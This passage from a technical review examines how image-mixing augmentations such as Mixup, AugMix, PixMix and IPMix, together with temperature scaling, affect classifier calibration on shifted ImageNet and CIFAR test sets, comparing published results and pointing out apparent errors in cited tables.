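| AugMix | 13.2 | 13.1 | 19.13 |
| PixMix | 11.0 | 12.3 | – |
| IPMix | – | 7.0 | – |
| RegMixup | – | – | 17.42 |

The three baseline results are close. Accuracy is also similar, at 36.0% to 36.4% for the baselines and 37.6% to 39.1% for Mixup, so the conflicting results reflect differences in the models' confidence.

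The high values are strange compared with the same network's other results. In the PixMix experiments, the Mixup network classified 37.7% of the renditions correctly. If its calibration error of 44.6% came from overconfidence, its mean confidence on them was probably around 80%, about as high as on clean photographs, where it was at most 83%. But on ImageNet-C-bar, where it classified 45% of the images correctly, its mean confidence was at most 58%. The network would have to be far more confident about renditions than about corrupted photographs, despite being less accurate on them.

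Underconfidence is even less likely. A network with 37.7% accuracy can be underconfident by at most 37.7 points on average. To reach an RMS error of 44.6% that way, it would need very low confidence on nearly every image and large differences in accuracy between bins.

AugMix's results also conflict, but less sharply. Its error is a third below the baseline's in the first two columns but only 7% below in the third. The consistency loss doesn't explain the difference, because Pinto and colleagues used it and Huang and colleagues probably did too.

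### Possible causes of the conflict

**The metric.** Using RMS error in one study and adaptive ECE in another can't explain the reversal. The difference between accuracy and confidence in a bin is never more than 1, so squaring it can't make it larger. For any one network and set of bins,

$$\text{RMS}^2 \le \text{ECE} \le \text{RMS}.$$

In the PixMix experiments, Mixup's ECE on ImageNet-R must therefore have been at least $0.446^2$, or 19.9%, while the baseline's was at most 19.7%. Mixup would have been worse than the baseline under either metric.

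Huang and colleagues' results may not be a fully independent replication of the PixMix experiments. Both papers report the same clean error rates, to a tenth of a point, for the baseline (23.9%), Cutout (22.6%), Mixup (22.7%) and CutMix (22.9%). That is unlikely for separately trained networks, especially since Huang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for 180 epochs instead of 90.

However, Mixup's calibration errors on ImageNet-R differ by 2.9 points between the two papers, and Cutout's are 14.6% in one and 19.7% in the other. Huang and colleagues may have taken the clean error rates from the earlier paper and measured calibration themselves, but they don't say so.

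**Mixing strength.** Pinto and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ for Mixup, and Huang and colleagues used 0.2 for both Mixup and CutMix. The PixMix paper doesn't give the value it used. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the larger label weight only from 0.94 to 0.90 on average, which seems far too little to raise the error from 14.7% to 41.7%. Stronger mixing should also reduce the error, because it should lower confidence and the high errors almost certainly come from overconfidence.

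The split between fine-tuning and training from scratch does match the results. Both experiments with high Mixup errors started from a trained network and used an initial learning rate of 0.01. Pinto and colleagues used 100 epochs and a learning rate of 0.1, which suggests that they trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned Mixup network in the PixMix experiments was better calibrated than the baseline on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. It isn't clear why fine-tuning with Mixup would make a network overconfident on renditions but not on corrupted photographs.

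The papers may also differ in how they reduced the network's 1,000 classes to the 200 in ImageNet-R, a step that ImageNet-C doesn't need. Dropping the other 800 logits before computing probabilities gives a different confidence from computing all 1,000 probabilities and then looking only at the 200.

Dropping the logits can also affect networks unequally. Suppose two networks both give their first choice a probability of 0.5. One gives the remaining 0.5 to a single similar class that is also among the 200, so dropping the other 800 leaves its confidence at 0.5. The other network spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly over 999 classes. Dropping 800 of them raises its confidence to

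$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 199/999} \approx 0.83.$$

Mixup might encourage the second pattern because its softened labels act partly like label smoothing, which gives every class a little probability. This could make label-mixing networks look very overconfident on ImageNet-R without affecting their results on ImageNet-C.

ImageNet-A also covers 200 classes, so it offers a partial check on this explanation. In the IPMix experiments, Mixup's calibration error is 2.3 points higher than the baseline's on ImageNet-A, compared with 21.8 points higher on ImageNet-R. The error on ImageNet-A is higher, as the explanation predicts, but it is not clear that the explanation accounts for the size of the gap.

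None of the three papers describes how the classes were reduced. Hendrycks and colleagues released code for PixMix that includes an ImageNet-R evaluation script, but its documentation doesn't describe the reduction either. The documentation links to trained weights only for PixMix, so checking the Mixup and CutMix results would require retraining those networks.

The published information therefore doesn't settle the conflict. The class reduction, the fine-tuning or both could have caused it, as could a mistake in the evaluation. The low value fits better with how Mixup behaves on other test sets, but it comes from one research group, and that experiment has no comparable result for CutMix. Neither value is a safe estimate of how well calibrated a Mixup network will be on renditions.

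### New photographs and sketches

Pinto and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. They averaged five training runs per method, which should reduce the effect of chance differences between runs. These are the adaptive ECE values without temperature scaling, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
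| Baseline | 4.90 | 9.58 | 20.48 | 22.94 | 52.30 |
| Mixup | 2.28 | 6.46 | 14.70 | 18.26 | 47.41 |
| RegMixup | 3.06 | 7.34 | 17.42 | 20.85 | 45.65 |
| AugMix | 4.28 | 3.94 (doubtful) | 19.13 | 21.25 | 51.35 |
| Ensemble of five | 3.61 | 7.94 | 17.32 | 19.35 | 51.64 |

The baseline's calibration worsens under natural shifts much as it does under corruption. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE if it is overconfident on nearly all images, which the confidence figures here assume. Compared with clean images, accuracy falls by 12 points and confidence by about 7 on ImageNet-V2, and by 52 and 34 points on ImageNet-Sketch. The drop in confidence is a little over 60% of the drop in accuracy on both datasets and on ImageNet-R, but only 36% on ImageNet-A.

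Mixup has a lower error than both the baseline and the ensemble on every test set, although ensembles had done best in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

Under the same assumption about overconfidence, we can separate higher accuracy from lower confidence. The table shows changes from the baseline in percentage points.

| Test set | Mixup: accuracy | Mixup: implied confidence | RegMixup: accuracy | RegMixup: implied confidence |
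|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.6 | −2.1 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +0.1 | −3.1 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| ImageNet-R | +2.6 | −3.1 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +1.6 | −3.1 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-A | +0.5 | −4.4 | +3.2 | −3.5 |

Mixup lowered confidence by about 3 points on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even though these sets differ greatly in difficulty. Slightly raising the temperature would have a similarly small and consistent effect, so temperature scaling the baseline could remove much of Mixup's advantage. On ImageNet-V2, lower confidence accounts for essentially all of the improvement.

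RegMixup is better calibrated than the baseline on renditions and sketches because it is more accurate, while its confidence is practically the same. It is also more accurate than Mixup on all five sets, but before temperature scaling it is less well calibrated on four of them.

The value of 3.94% reported for AugMix on ImageNet-V2 is probably a mistake. If it were correct, AugMix would be better calibrated on ImageNet-V2 than on clean images, although its accuracy was 12 points lower there. It would also have lowered confidence by about 5 points on ImageNet-V2 but by less than half a point on clean images. The same value appears in the paper's table of results after temperature scaling, so someone may have copied it into the wrong table. On the other three shifted sets, AugMix improved calibration by only 1 to 2 points.

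### Why every method looks overconfident on ImageNet-A

Selecting photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, as the makers of ImageNet-A did, produces apparent overconfidence even if that network is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a calibrated network classifies 500 photographs with a confidence of 0.9 and another 500 with a confidence of 0.5. It gets 50 of the first group and 250 of the second wrong. On a new test set made up of these 300 photographs, the same network will have an accuracy of zero and a mean confidence of 0.57, a signed gap of +57 points. The gap arises because the new test set leaves out every photograph the network classified correctly.

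The effect is weaker for a different network because it won't make exactly the same mistakes, but every method in these experiments still had an accuracy below 8% on ImageNet-A.

The IPMix experiments also include ImageNet-A. The last column of the table is the sum of the accuracy and the RMS error, which is the highest possible mean confidence. All values are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | RMS error | Upper limit on mean confidence |
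|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.2 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| CutMix | 7.2 | 48.0 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 3.8 | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| PixMix | 5.9 | 44.0 | 49.9 |
| IPMix | 6.6 | 30.0 | 36.6 |

On ImageNet-A, Mixup is slightly worse calibrated than the baseline in these results, whereas Pinto and colleagues found it 4.9 points better. The two sets of results also differ on ImageNet-R, where the gap is much larger. CutMix has the highest accuracy on ImageNet-A but a higher calibration error than the baseline.

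IPMix is the exception, with a calibration error 13.5 points below the next best method's. PixMix is almost as accurate, so higher accuracy explains little of this gap, and IPMix must have been much less confident on these photographs. IPMix also had the lowest calibration error on ImageNet-R, at 7.0%. Its accuracy there was 6.6 points higher than the baseline's, and its confidence was roughly 6 points lower.

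No single component of IPMix explains the result. Huang and colleagues removed the patches, the whole-image mixing and the ordinary image operations one at a time. Calibration error rose to 31.1–33.5% on ImageNet-A and 7.4–8.1% on ImageNet-R, but each reduced version was still far better calibrated than PixMix.

The way IPMix combines its operations may matter more. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues compared the usual design, which averages several separately altered copies, with one that applies all the operations in a single sequence. The averaged copies gave an RMS error of 3.8% and the single sequence gave 13.5%, with nearly the same accuracy. They didn't repeat this comparison on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R.

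The ImageNet results for IPMix also omit calibration on clean images. Without that measurement, a user can't tell whether IPMix lowers the network's confidence only on difficult photographs or on all of them. A general drop in confidence would look just as good on ImageNet-A but could make the network underconfident in ordinary use.

### Accuracy gains shrink outside the corruption benchmarks

AugMix and PixMix improve calibration on corrupted images largely because classifiers trained with them make fewer mistakes. That benefit should carry over to natural shifts only if the classifiers also make fewer mistakes on those images. The table gives accuracy gains from the IPMix experiments, in percentage points above the baseline, and they are smaller under natural shifts than on corrupted images. ObjectNet, the last test set in the table, contains photographs of everyday objects.

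| Training | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 6.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| CutMix | 2.4 | −0.4 | −2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 5.9 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| PixMix | 13.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| IPMix | 12.3 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

PixMix's gain is 13 points on corrupted images but 1 to 5 points on the other sets. The gain is larger on sketches and renditions than on new photographs, perhaps because mixing in fractals makes a network rely less on the textures that drawings lack.

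The effect on calibration is clearest in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pinto and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer test sets with the same ten classes and natural rather than synthetic shifts. The values are adaptive ECE in per cent, without temperature scaling. AugMix appears only for the wide residual network because they couldn't get it to train well with the ResNet-50.

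| Network and training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network: baseline | 15.92 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
| Wide residual network: AugMix | 5.77 | 4.10 | 9.61 |
| Wide residual network: RegMixup | 8.36 | 3.02 | 7.03 |
| ResNet-50: baseline | 17.30 | 7.39 | 12.24 |
| ResNet-50: Mixup | 11.35 | 4.05 | 7.72 |
| ResNet-50: RegMixup | 11.51 | 4.15 | 8.23 |

AugMix cut calibration error by 64% on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, but by only 32% on CIFAR-10.1 and 13% on CIFAR-10.2. Its accuracy gain also fell, from 13.4 points on CIFAR-10-C to about 1 point on each of the other two sets. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix benefits from training on synthetic changes that have something in common with the synthetic corruptions, though they are not identical.

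Mixup's advantage was much more stable. With the ResNet-50, it cut the error by 34% on CIFAR-10-C, 45% on CIFAR-10.1 and 37% on CIFAR-10.2. Lower confidence helps wherever the baseline is overconfident, whether or not the test images resemble the training blends. This also explains why a user comparing AugMix with RegMixup would reach opposite conclusions on CIFAR-10-C and the newer photographs.

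Calibration gains from training on noise carry over even less well. In the PixMix paper's appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues report results for ANT, which adds noise chosen to mislead the network. ANT cut the RMS calibration error on ImageNet-C from 12.0% to 10.3% but raised it on ImageNet-R from 19.7% to 22.9%. Training with speckle noise moved both errors in the same directions but by less, to 11.6% on ImageNet-C and 20.9% on ImageNet-R. Both methods made the networks more accurate on renditions, so their confidence must have risen by more than their accuracy.

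PixMix avoided this problem in both experiments that measured its calibration on ImageNet-R. In the PixMix paper, it lowered RMS calibration error by 8.7 points relative to the baseline and raised accuracy by 3.7 points. The accuracy gain could account for part of the reduction in error, and the rest probably came from a drop of about 5 points in confidence. On ImageNet-C-bar, higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement. PixMix's calibration gains therefore carried over to renditions better than its accuracy gains did.

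Lower confidence can produce an even lower RMS calibration error on ImageNet-R without any gain in accuracy. One of the adversarially trained networks in the same appendix had an RMS error of 10.2%, below PixMix's 11.0%, although it was less accurate than the baseline on both clean images and renditions. Stylized ImageNet had the highest accuracy on renditions in the main comparison, 41.5%, but its RMS error of 16.2% was well above those of AugMix and PixMix.

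## How much of the gain remains after temperature scaling?

Temperature scaling removes most of Mixup's calibration gain on ImageNet's natural shifts. More of the gain remains on CIFAR-10-C, although some of the published figures are probably wrong. Scaling can also worsen calibration on corrupted images. If mixing has left a network underconfident on clean images, the best temperature for those images is below 1, which raises confidence on every image, including corrupted ones where confidence was already high enough.

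### Fitting one temperature

The usual procedure is to run the trained network on $n$ held-out clean images, keep the logits, and search for the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_{j,y_j}(T), \qquad p_{jk}(T) = \frac{\exp(z_{jk}/T)}{\sum_{i}\exp(z_{ji}/T)}$$

Here $y_j$ is the true class of image $j$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition that the best temperature satisfies:

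$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} z_{j,y_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} p_{jk}(T)\, z_{jk}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities. An overconfident network puts too much probability on the classes with the largest logits, so the right side is too large. Raising $T$ above 1 spreads the probability out and lowers the right side until the two are equal. In an underconfident network the right side is too small, so the fitted $T$ is below 1.

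The two invented models from earlier, a baseline and a second model with 12 points less confidence, show what happens when the images then change. Suppose there are two classes and a model has the same confidence $c$ on every image in a set. If its accuracy on the set is $a$, the best temperature is

$$T = \frac{\log\frac{c}{1-c}}{\log\frac{a}{1-a}}.$$

The table gives this temperature for each set, along with the signed gap before and after scaling with the clean temperature.

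| Images | Baseline: best $T$ | Gap before | Gap after | Second model: best $T$ | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.32 | +3 | 0 | 0.62 | −9 | 0 |
| Severity 3 | 1.81 | +13 | +7 | 1.05 | +1 | +12 |
| Severity 5 | 7.9 | +24 | +18 | 4.1 | +12 | +21 |

The best temperature rises with corruption severity for both models, so the temperature fitted on clean images is too low for corrupted ones. It still improves the baseline's calibration, but at severity 3 it increases the second model's calibration gap from 1 point to 12. The simpler correction used earlier, which moved every confidence by the same number of points, left the two models equally well calibrated. Temperature scaling leaves the second model worse calibrated than the baseline because it moves middling confidences by more points than very high ones.

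### ImageNet figures after scaling

Pinto and colleagues, who developed RegMixup (Mixup plus a loss on clean images), published calibration errors with and without temperature scaling. They searched temperatures from 0.1 to 10 and chose the one that gave the lowest ECE, rather than the lowest cross-entropy. On ImageNet, they set aside a tenth of the test images for the search. The paper does not list AugMix's temperature. The values below are adaptive ECE after scaling, in per cent.

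| Training | $T$ | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.19 | 1.81 | 4.13 | 13.56 | 14.48 | 44.90 |
| Mixup | 1.06 | 1.29 | 4.28 | 12.08 | 15.26 | 44.63 |
| RegMixup | 1.14 | 1.37 | 3.38 | 13.30 | 15.35 | 41.18 |
| AugMix | – | 2.05 | 3.94 | 11.24 | 14.26 | 42.83 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.29 | 1.38 | 4.02 | 13.55 | 17.32 | 42.88 |

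Before scaling, Mixup's error was lower than the baseline's on all five sets. After scaling, its advantage shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.5 on ImageNet-R and from 4.9 to 0.3 on ImageNet-A. Mixup goes from 4.7 points better than the baseline to 0.8 worse on ImageNet-Sketch, and from 3.1 better to 0.2 worse on ImageNet-V2. Most of what Mixup did for these networks was therefore equivalent to a slightly higher temperature. If Mixup had only divided the logits by a constant, that constant would be the ratio of the two fitted temperatures, $1.19/1.06 \approx 1.12$.

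Mixup's remaining calibration lead on ImageNet-R could come from its higher accuracy, which was 2.6 points above the baseline's. But Mixup was also 1.6 points more accurate on sketches, where it has no calibration lead left. Differences of a point or less in this table may not be meaningful.

After temperature scaling, AugMix's lead over the baseline on the renditions in ImageNet-R grows from 1.4 points to 2.3, and it has the lowest calibration error of the five methods there. This suggests that AugMix doesn't work mainly by lowering confidence. On sketches and new photographs, though, it is only 0.2 points ahead of the baseline.

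Pinto and colleagues report the same adaptive ECE for AugMix on ImageNet-V2 before and after scaling, 3.94%. The scaled figure is probably right and the unscaled one is probably a copy of it, because the ordinary ECE after scaling is close, at 3.97%. The two measures are within 0.06 points of each other after scaling for every method on ImageNet-V2.

After temperature scaling, RegMixup still leads the baseline by 3.7 points on ImageNet-A and 0.8 points on ImageNet-V2. It is level with the baseline on renditions and slightly worse on sketches.

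### CIFAR figures after scaling

The best temperatures for the baseline and Mixup differ far more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. For the wide residual network, the best temperature on CIFAR-10 is 1.32 for the baseline and 0.73 for Mixup, a ratio of 1.8, compared with 1.2 on CIFAR-100. The table shows adaptive ECE in per cent on corrupted images, before and after scaling.

| Network and training | $T$, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C before | CIFAR-10-C after | $T$, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C before | CIFAR-100-C after |
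|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network: baseline | 1.32 | 15.92 | 12.62 | 1.33 | 17.38 | 9.94 |
| Wide residual network: Mixup | 0.73 | 7.93 | 7.93 | 1.09 | 16.54 | 10.45 |
| Wide residual network: RegMixup | 1.12 | 8.36 | 9.08 | 1.23 | 10.49 | 7.93 |
| Wide residual network: AugMix | – | 5.77 | 4.56 | – | 13.67 | 12.15 |
| Wide residual network: ensemble of five | 1.31 | 13.52 | 10.31 | 1.11 | 13.47 | 12.36 |
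| ResNet-50: baseline | 1.51 | 17.30 | 12.29 | 1.42 | 25.17 | 19.76 |
| ResNet-50: Mixup | 0.82 | 11.35 | 10.75 | 1.21 | 21.52 | 12.63 |
| ResNet-50: RegMixup | 1.31 | 11.51 | 11.37 | 1.21 | 13.68 | 11.47 |
| ResNet-50: ensemble of five | 1.42 | 13.99 | 12.68 | 1.21 | 19.76 | 12.36 |

AugMix keeps most of its advantage on CIFAR-10-C, as expected from its large gain in accuracy. Temperature scaling reduces its lead over the baseline only from 10.2 points to 8.1. Mixup keeps 4.7 points of its 8.0-point lead with the wide residual network, but only 1.5 of 6.0 with the ResNet-50.

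The results on CIFAR-100-C are less consistent. With the wide residual network, Mixup's small lead disappears, and AugMix goes from 3.7 points ahead of the baseline to 2.2 points behind. With the ResNet-50, Mixup's lead doubles to 7.1 points. RegMixup is the only mixing method that stays ahead of the baseline in all four comparisons.

Two entries are identical before and after scaling although the temperature is not 1. One is the 7.93% error for the wide residual network with Mixup on CIFAR-10-C. A temperature of 0.73 changes every confidence substantially, so the error is very unlikely to have stayed the same. The network's ordinary ECE after scaling is 7.54%, which suggests that the scaled value is roughly right and may have been copied into the unscaled entry by mistake. In that case, Mixup's lead of 4.7 points after scaling is sound, but its lead before scaling is unknown.

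The other is the ResNet-50 with Mixup on clean CIFAR-100 images, at 7.47% with a temperature of 1.21. This scaled value looks wrong, because fitting the temperature should have brought the calibration error on clean images close to the baseline's 2.94%. The ordinary ECE after scaling is just as high, at 7.49%, so someone may have run this evaluation without applying the temperature.

Other entries are suspicious because scaling raises their calibration error. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, so it can raise the error only if the network is underconfident. RegMixup's error on CIFAR-10-C rises from 8.36% to 9.08% with a temperature of 1.12, which would require the network to be overconfident on clean images and underconfident on corrupted ones. AugMix's error rises even on clean CIFAR-100 images, from 5.23% to 5.54%, so its temperature didn't fit the images it was meant for. This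 may also explain its poor result on CIFAR-100-C after scaling.

Temperature scaling does the clearest harm on newly collected photographs. It raises the calibration error of the ResNet-50 trained with Mixup from 4.05% to 5.72% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 7.72% to 10.59% on CIFAR-10.2. The baseline's error falls to 4.36% and 8.89%, so Mixup is now worse on both. Mixup's temperature was 0.82, which made the network more confident even though these images are harder. RegMixup's temperature was 1.31, and its error falls to 2.89% and 6.74%, the lowest of any method with this network.

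### Are Mixup networks harder to recalibrate?

In 2019, *On Mixup Training* suggested combining Mixup with temperature scaling, since one acts during training and the other afterwards. Wang and colleagues later tested that combination on clean images. They trained four residual networks on each of four datasets with three values of $\alpha$, giving 48 comparisons with ordinary training. Before scaling, Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of them.

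They then measured the error in two more ways, once with a temperature fitted on held-out images and once with the best temperature for the test images. Mixup was worse in about 82% of these comparisons. The second measurement rules out a badly chosen temperature as the explanation, because even the best single temperature usually left more error in the Mixup networks. This was more common for the two deeper networks.

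The table shows the average change in ECE relative to ordinary training, in percentage points, with a temperature fitted on held-out images. Positive numbers mean worse calibration.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, $\alpha = 0.1$ | +0.28 | +0.34 | −0.84 | +0.14 |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 0.5$ | +0.47 | +0.34 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | +0.36 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.51 |
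| Softened labels, no random noise | +0.55 | +0.91 | +2.24 | +1.26 |
| Split labels, unblended images | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| Blends within one class | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.13 |
| Blends with the first label only | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.27 |
| Separated outputs | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.53 | −0.08 |

The two partial versions of Mixup with softened labels have the worst calibration on every dataset, which supports the view that the confidence penalty causes the harm. But the harm from Mixup itself is small. On Tiny-ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's ECE from 20.5% to 1.2% and the Mixup network's, with $\alpha = 1$, from 7.4% to 1.7%. Mixup therefore lowered ECE by about 13 points before scaling and raised it by half a point after. On CIFAR-100, however, weak mixing improved the calibration of all four networks even after scaling.

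The last row of the table is the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. They blend the same two images twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and assume that the network's output on a blend is the same blend of its outputs on the two images. This gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution for the first image

$$\hat{y}_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,f(\tilde{x}_1) - (1-\lambda_1)\,f(\tilde{x}_2)}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

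where $f(\tilde{x}_1)$ and $f(\tilde{x}_2)$ are the outputs, before the softmax, on the two blends. Training then compares the recovered output with the image's own one-hot label. The network still trains on blended images, but no label is split. In the version shown, which applies the separation at several layers and keeps the two weights at least a half apart, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.4 points on average over ordinary training. Wang and colleagues did not test any of these networks on corrupted images.

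Later work partly supports this finding. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also found that Mixup was worse calibrated than ordinary training after temperature scaling. It notes that existing theory about Mixup mostly concerns accuracy, and that an analysis of calibration would have to include temperature scaling because it can change the ranking of methods. Pinto and colleagues got mixed results on clean images. After scaling, Mixup was better calibrated than the baseline with the wide residual network but worse with the ResNet-50. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the result also depends on the measure, since Mixup's adaptive ECE was higher than the baseline's (2.17% against 1.45%) but its ordinary ECE was lower (0.59% against 1.38%).

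Chidambaram and Ge reach the opposite conclusion with noisy training labels. In their experiments, temperature scaling could make a significant difference to ordinary networks but changed Mixup networks very little, and it did not close the gap between them. Most of the changes in ECE were within one standard deviation. Their results probably conflict with those of Wang and colleagues because the training labels differ. Networks trained on the clean labels of the standard datasets have less of the uneven overconfidence that a single temperature can't correct.

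### Adding unrelated pictures to the held-out set

One proposal for allowing for an expected shift is to fit the temperature on randomly altered held-out images, but how well this works depends on how closely the alterations resemble the real shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a method that doesn't require guessing the shift. They added photographs of textures to the set of clean held-out images, about one for every ten, and gave each texture a label with equal probability for every class. They then fitted the temperature on the combined set as usual.

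No class is correct for a texture photograph, so a confident prediction on one raises the loss. This makes the fitted temperature higher than it would be with clean images alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides from different hospitals and drawings of everyday objects. For single networks, adding the textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical images that look nothing like them. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate energy-based method designed for shifted images. On five of the tasks, though, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on clean test images, which is what a temperature too high for those images would produce.

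The textures did not help ensembles of three networks and often made their calibration worse. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the extra increase in temperature may have lowered it too far. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift when each network's temperature was fitted separately on ordinary held-out images before averaging.

None of the five training strategies in the study used Mixup, CutMix, AugMix or PixMix. The closest is label smoothing, which resembles Mixup's mixing of labels. Before recalibration, label smoothing combined with a term that rewards spread-out predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy training. After recalibration, no training strategy was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. Mixup's lead on ImageNet disappeared in much the same way.

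The textures might especially help a Mixup network whose fitted temperature is below 1, as on CIFAR-10, because they would raise that temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues' results don't establish this, and a network already underconfident on clean images could become more so.

### TrustMix on severely corrupted images

*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each image. It works on a finished network and, despite its name, does not blend training images. It measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images, and a small added network turns that distance into a weight between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the distance grows. The method uses this weight to blend the original logits with a fallback based on the network's average logits on the training set, so the fallback counts more for images further from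 the training data. Like temperature scaling, TrustMix needs only clean held-out images for fitting.

Ziomek and colleagues tested this at corruption severity 5. The table gives ECE in per cent. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | Clean: unscaled | Clean: temperature | Severity 5: unscaled | Severity 5: temperature | Severity 5: TrustMix |
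|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 25.3 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 11.4 | 2.4 | 33.2 | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 19.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 13.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 18.3 | 6.9 |

On CIFAR, temperature scaling reduced calibration error on corrupted images, as Ovadia and colleagues had found. On ImageNet, it more than tripled the transformer's error and more than quadrupled the ResNet-152's. Before scaling, both ImageNet networks were also better calibrated on severely corrupted images than on clean ones. This pattern matches the second invented model and implies that the networks were underconfident on clean images and received temperatures below 1.

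Label mixing may be part of the reason. Ziomek and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks with standard augmentation but used pretrained ImageNet networks from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Torchvision's recipe for training ViT-B/16 on ImageNet includes Mixup with $\alpha = 0.2$, CutMix with $\alpha = 1$ and label smoothing of 0.11. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* gives almost the same three settings for a ResNet-50.

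The TrustMix paper doesn't specify which version of ResNet-152 it used. The network's clean ECE of 13.2% is more than twice the 5.48% that Guo and colleagues measured for a 152-layer network in 2017, which suggests that it was trained with the newer kind of recipe. The paper therefore probably tested TrustMix on networks trained with label mixing, but it doesn't discuss their training or include versions trained without mixing. Label smoothing alone could have made the networks underconfident.

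TrustMix avoided most of the damage from temperature scaling while keeping the clean error below 2% on both ImageNet networks. On corrupted images, it did not clearly improve on the uncorrected networks. The ResNet-152's error was 2.9 points lower without correction, which exceeds the 95% margin of about 2.3 points implied by the paper's intervals. Cross-entropy on these images was also slightly lower without correction, at 3.49 against 3.67 for the ResNet-152 and 3.25 against 3.28 for the transformer.

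The low calibration errors before temperature scaling may also understate how miscalibrated these networks are. Ziomek and colleagues applied one randomly chosen corruption to each ImageNet test image and computed a single ECE over the mixture, so underconfidence on mild corruptions such as brightness could cancel overconfidence on harder ones within the same bin.

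## How do these gains compare with those from architecture and pretraining?

A user can choose a different architecture or start from a network pretrained on a larger set of images. Either choice can reduce calibration error under shift by about as much as mixing images does, and often raises accuracy more. This comparison is rough because the main studies seldom change one thing at a time. Some modern architectures are also usually trained with Mixup and CutMix, so an apparent effect of architecture may partly be an effect of mixing.

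### Architecture and size

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern networks were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. They found that depth, width, weight decay and batch normalization (layers that rescale a network's internal signals) all influenced calibration. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues checked whether newer image classifiers had the same problem. Their main comparison included these families:

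- ViT, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with a design from language models;
- MLP-Mixer, which processes patches using only simple fully connected layers;
- BiT, a family of residual networks;
- ResNeXt-WSL, which learned from social media images with hashtags as labels;
- SimCLR, which learned from images without labels;
- CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

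The first three had been pretrained on large labelled datasets. All the networks except CLIP were then trained on ImageNet. CLIP instead used the names of the classes to classify the test images.

ViT and MLP-Mixer were among the best calibrated models on clean images, before and after temperature scaling. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy, while SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL tended to be worse calibrated than ordinary residual networks of similar accuracy. On ImageNet-C, calibration error generally rose with corruption severity, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer. This advantage remained after temperature scaling, whereas most of Mixup's advantage on ImageNet's natural shifts did not.

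The ranking carried over to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. If no other network was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given network on clean ImageNet, none was on these sets either. In an earlier comparison of methods for correcting a network's probabilities, however, Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean images did not usually predict good calibration under shift. A test on clean images is therefore a better guide for choosing an architecture than for choosing a mixing method.

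Within most model families, the larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption, especially after temperature scaling. In one pair of ViTs, the larger network had an ECE of 1.7% on clean images, compared with 1.0% for the smaller one, but its error rate was 11.8% rather than 19.4%.

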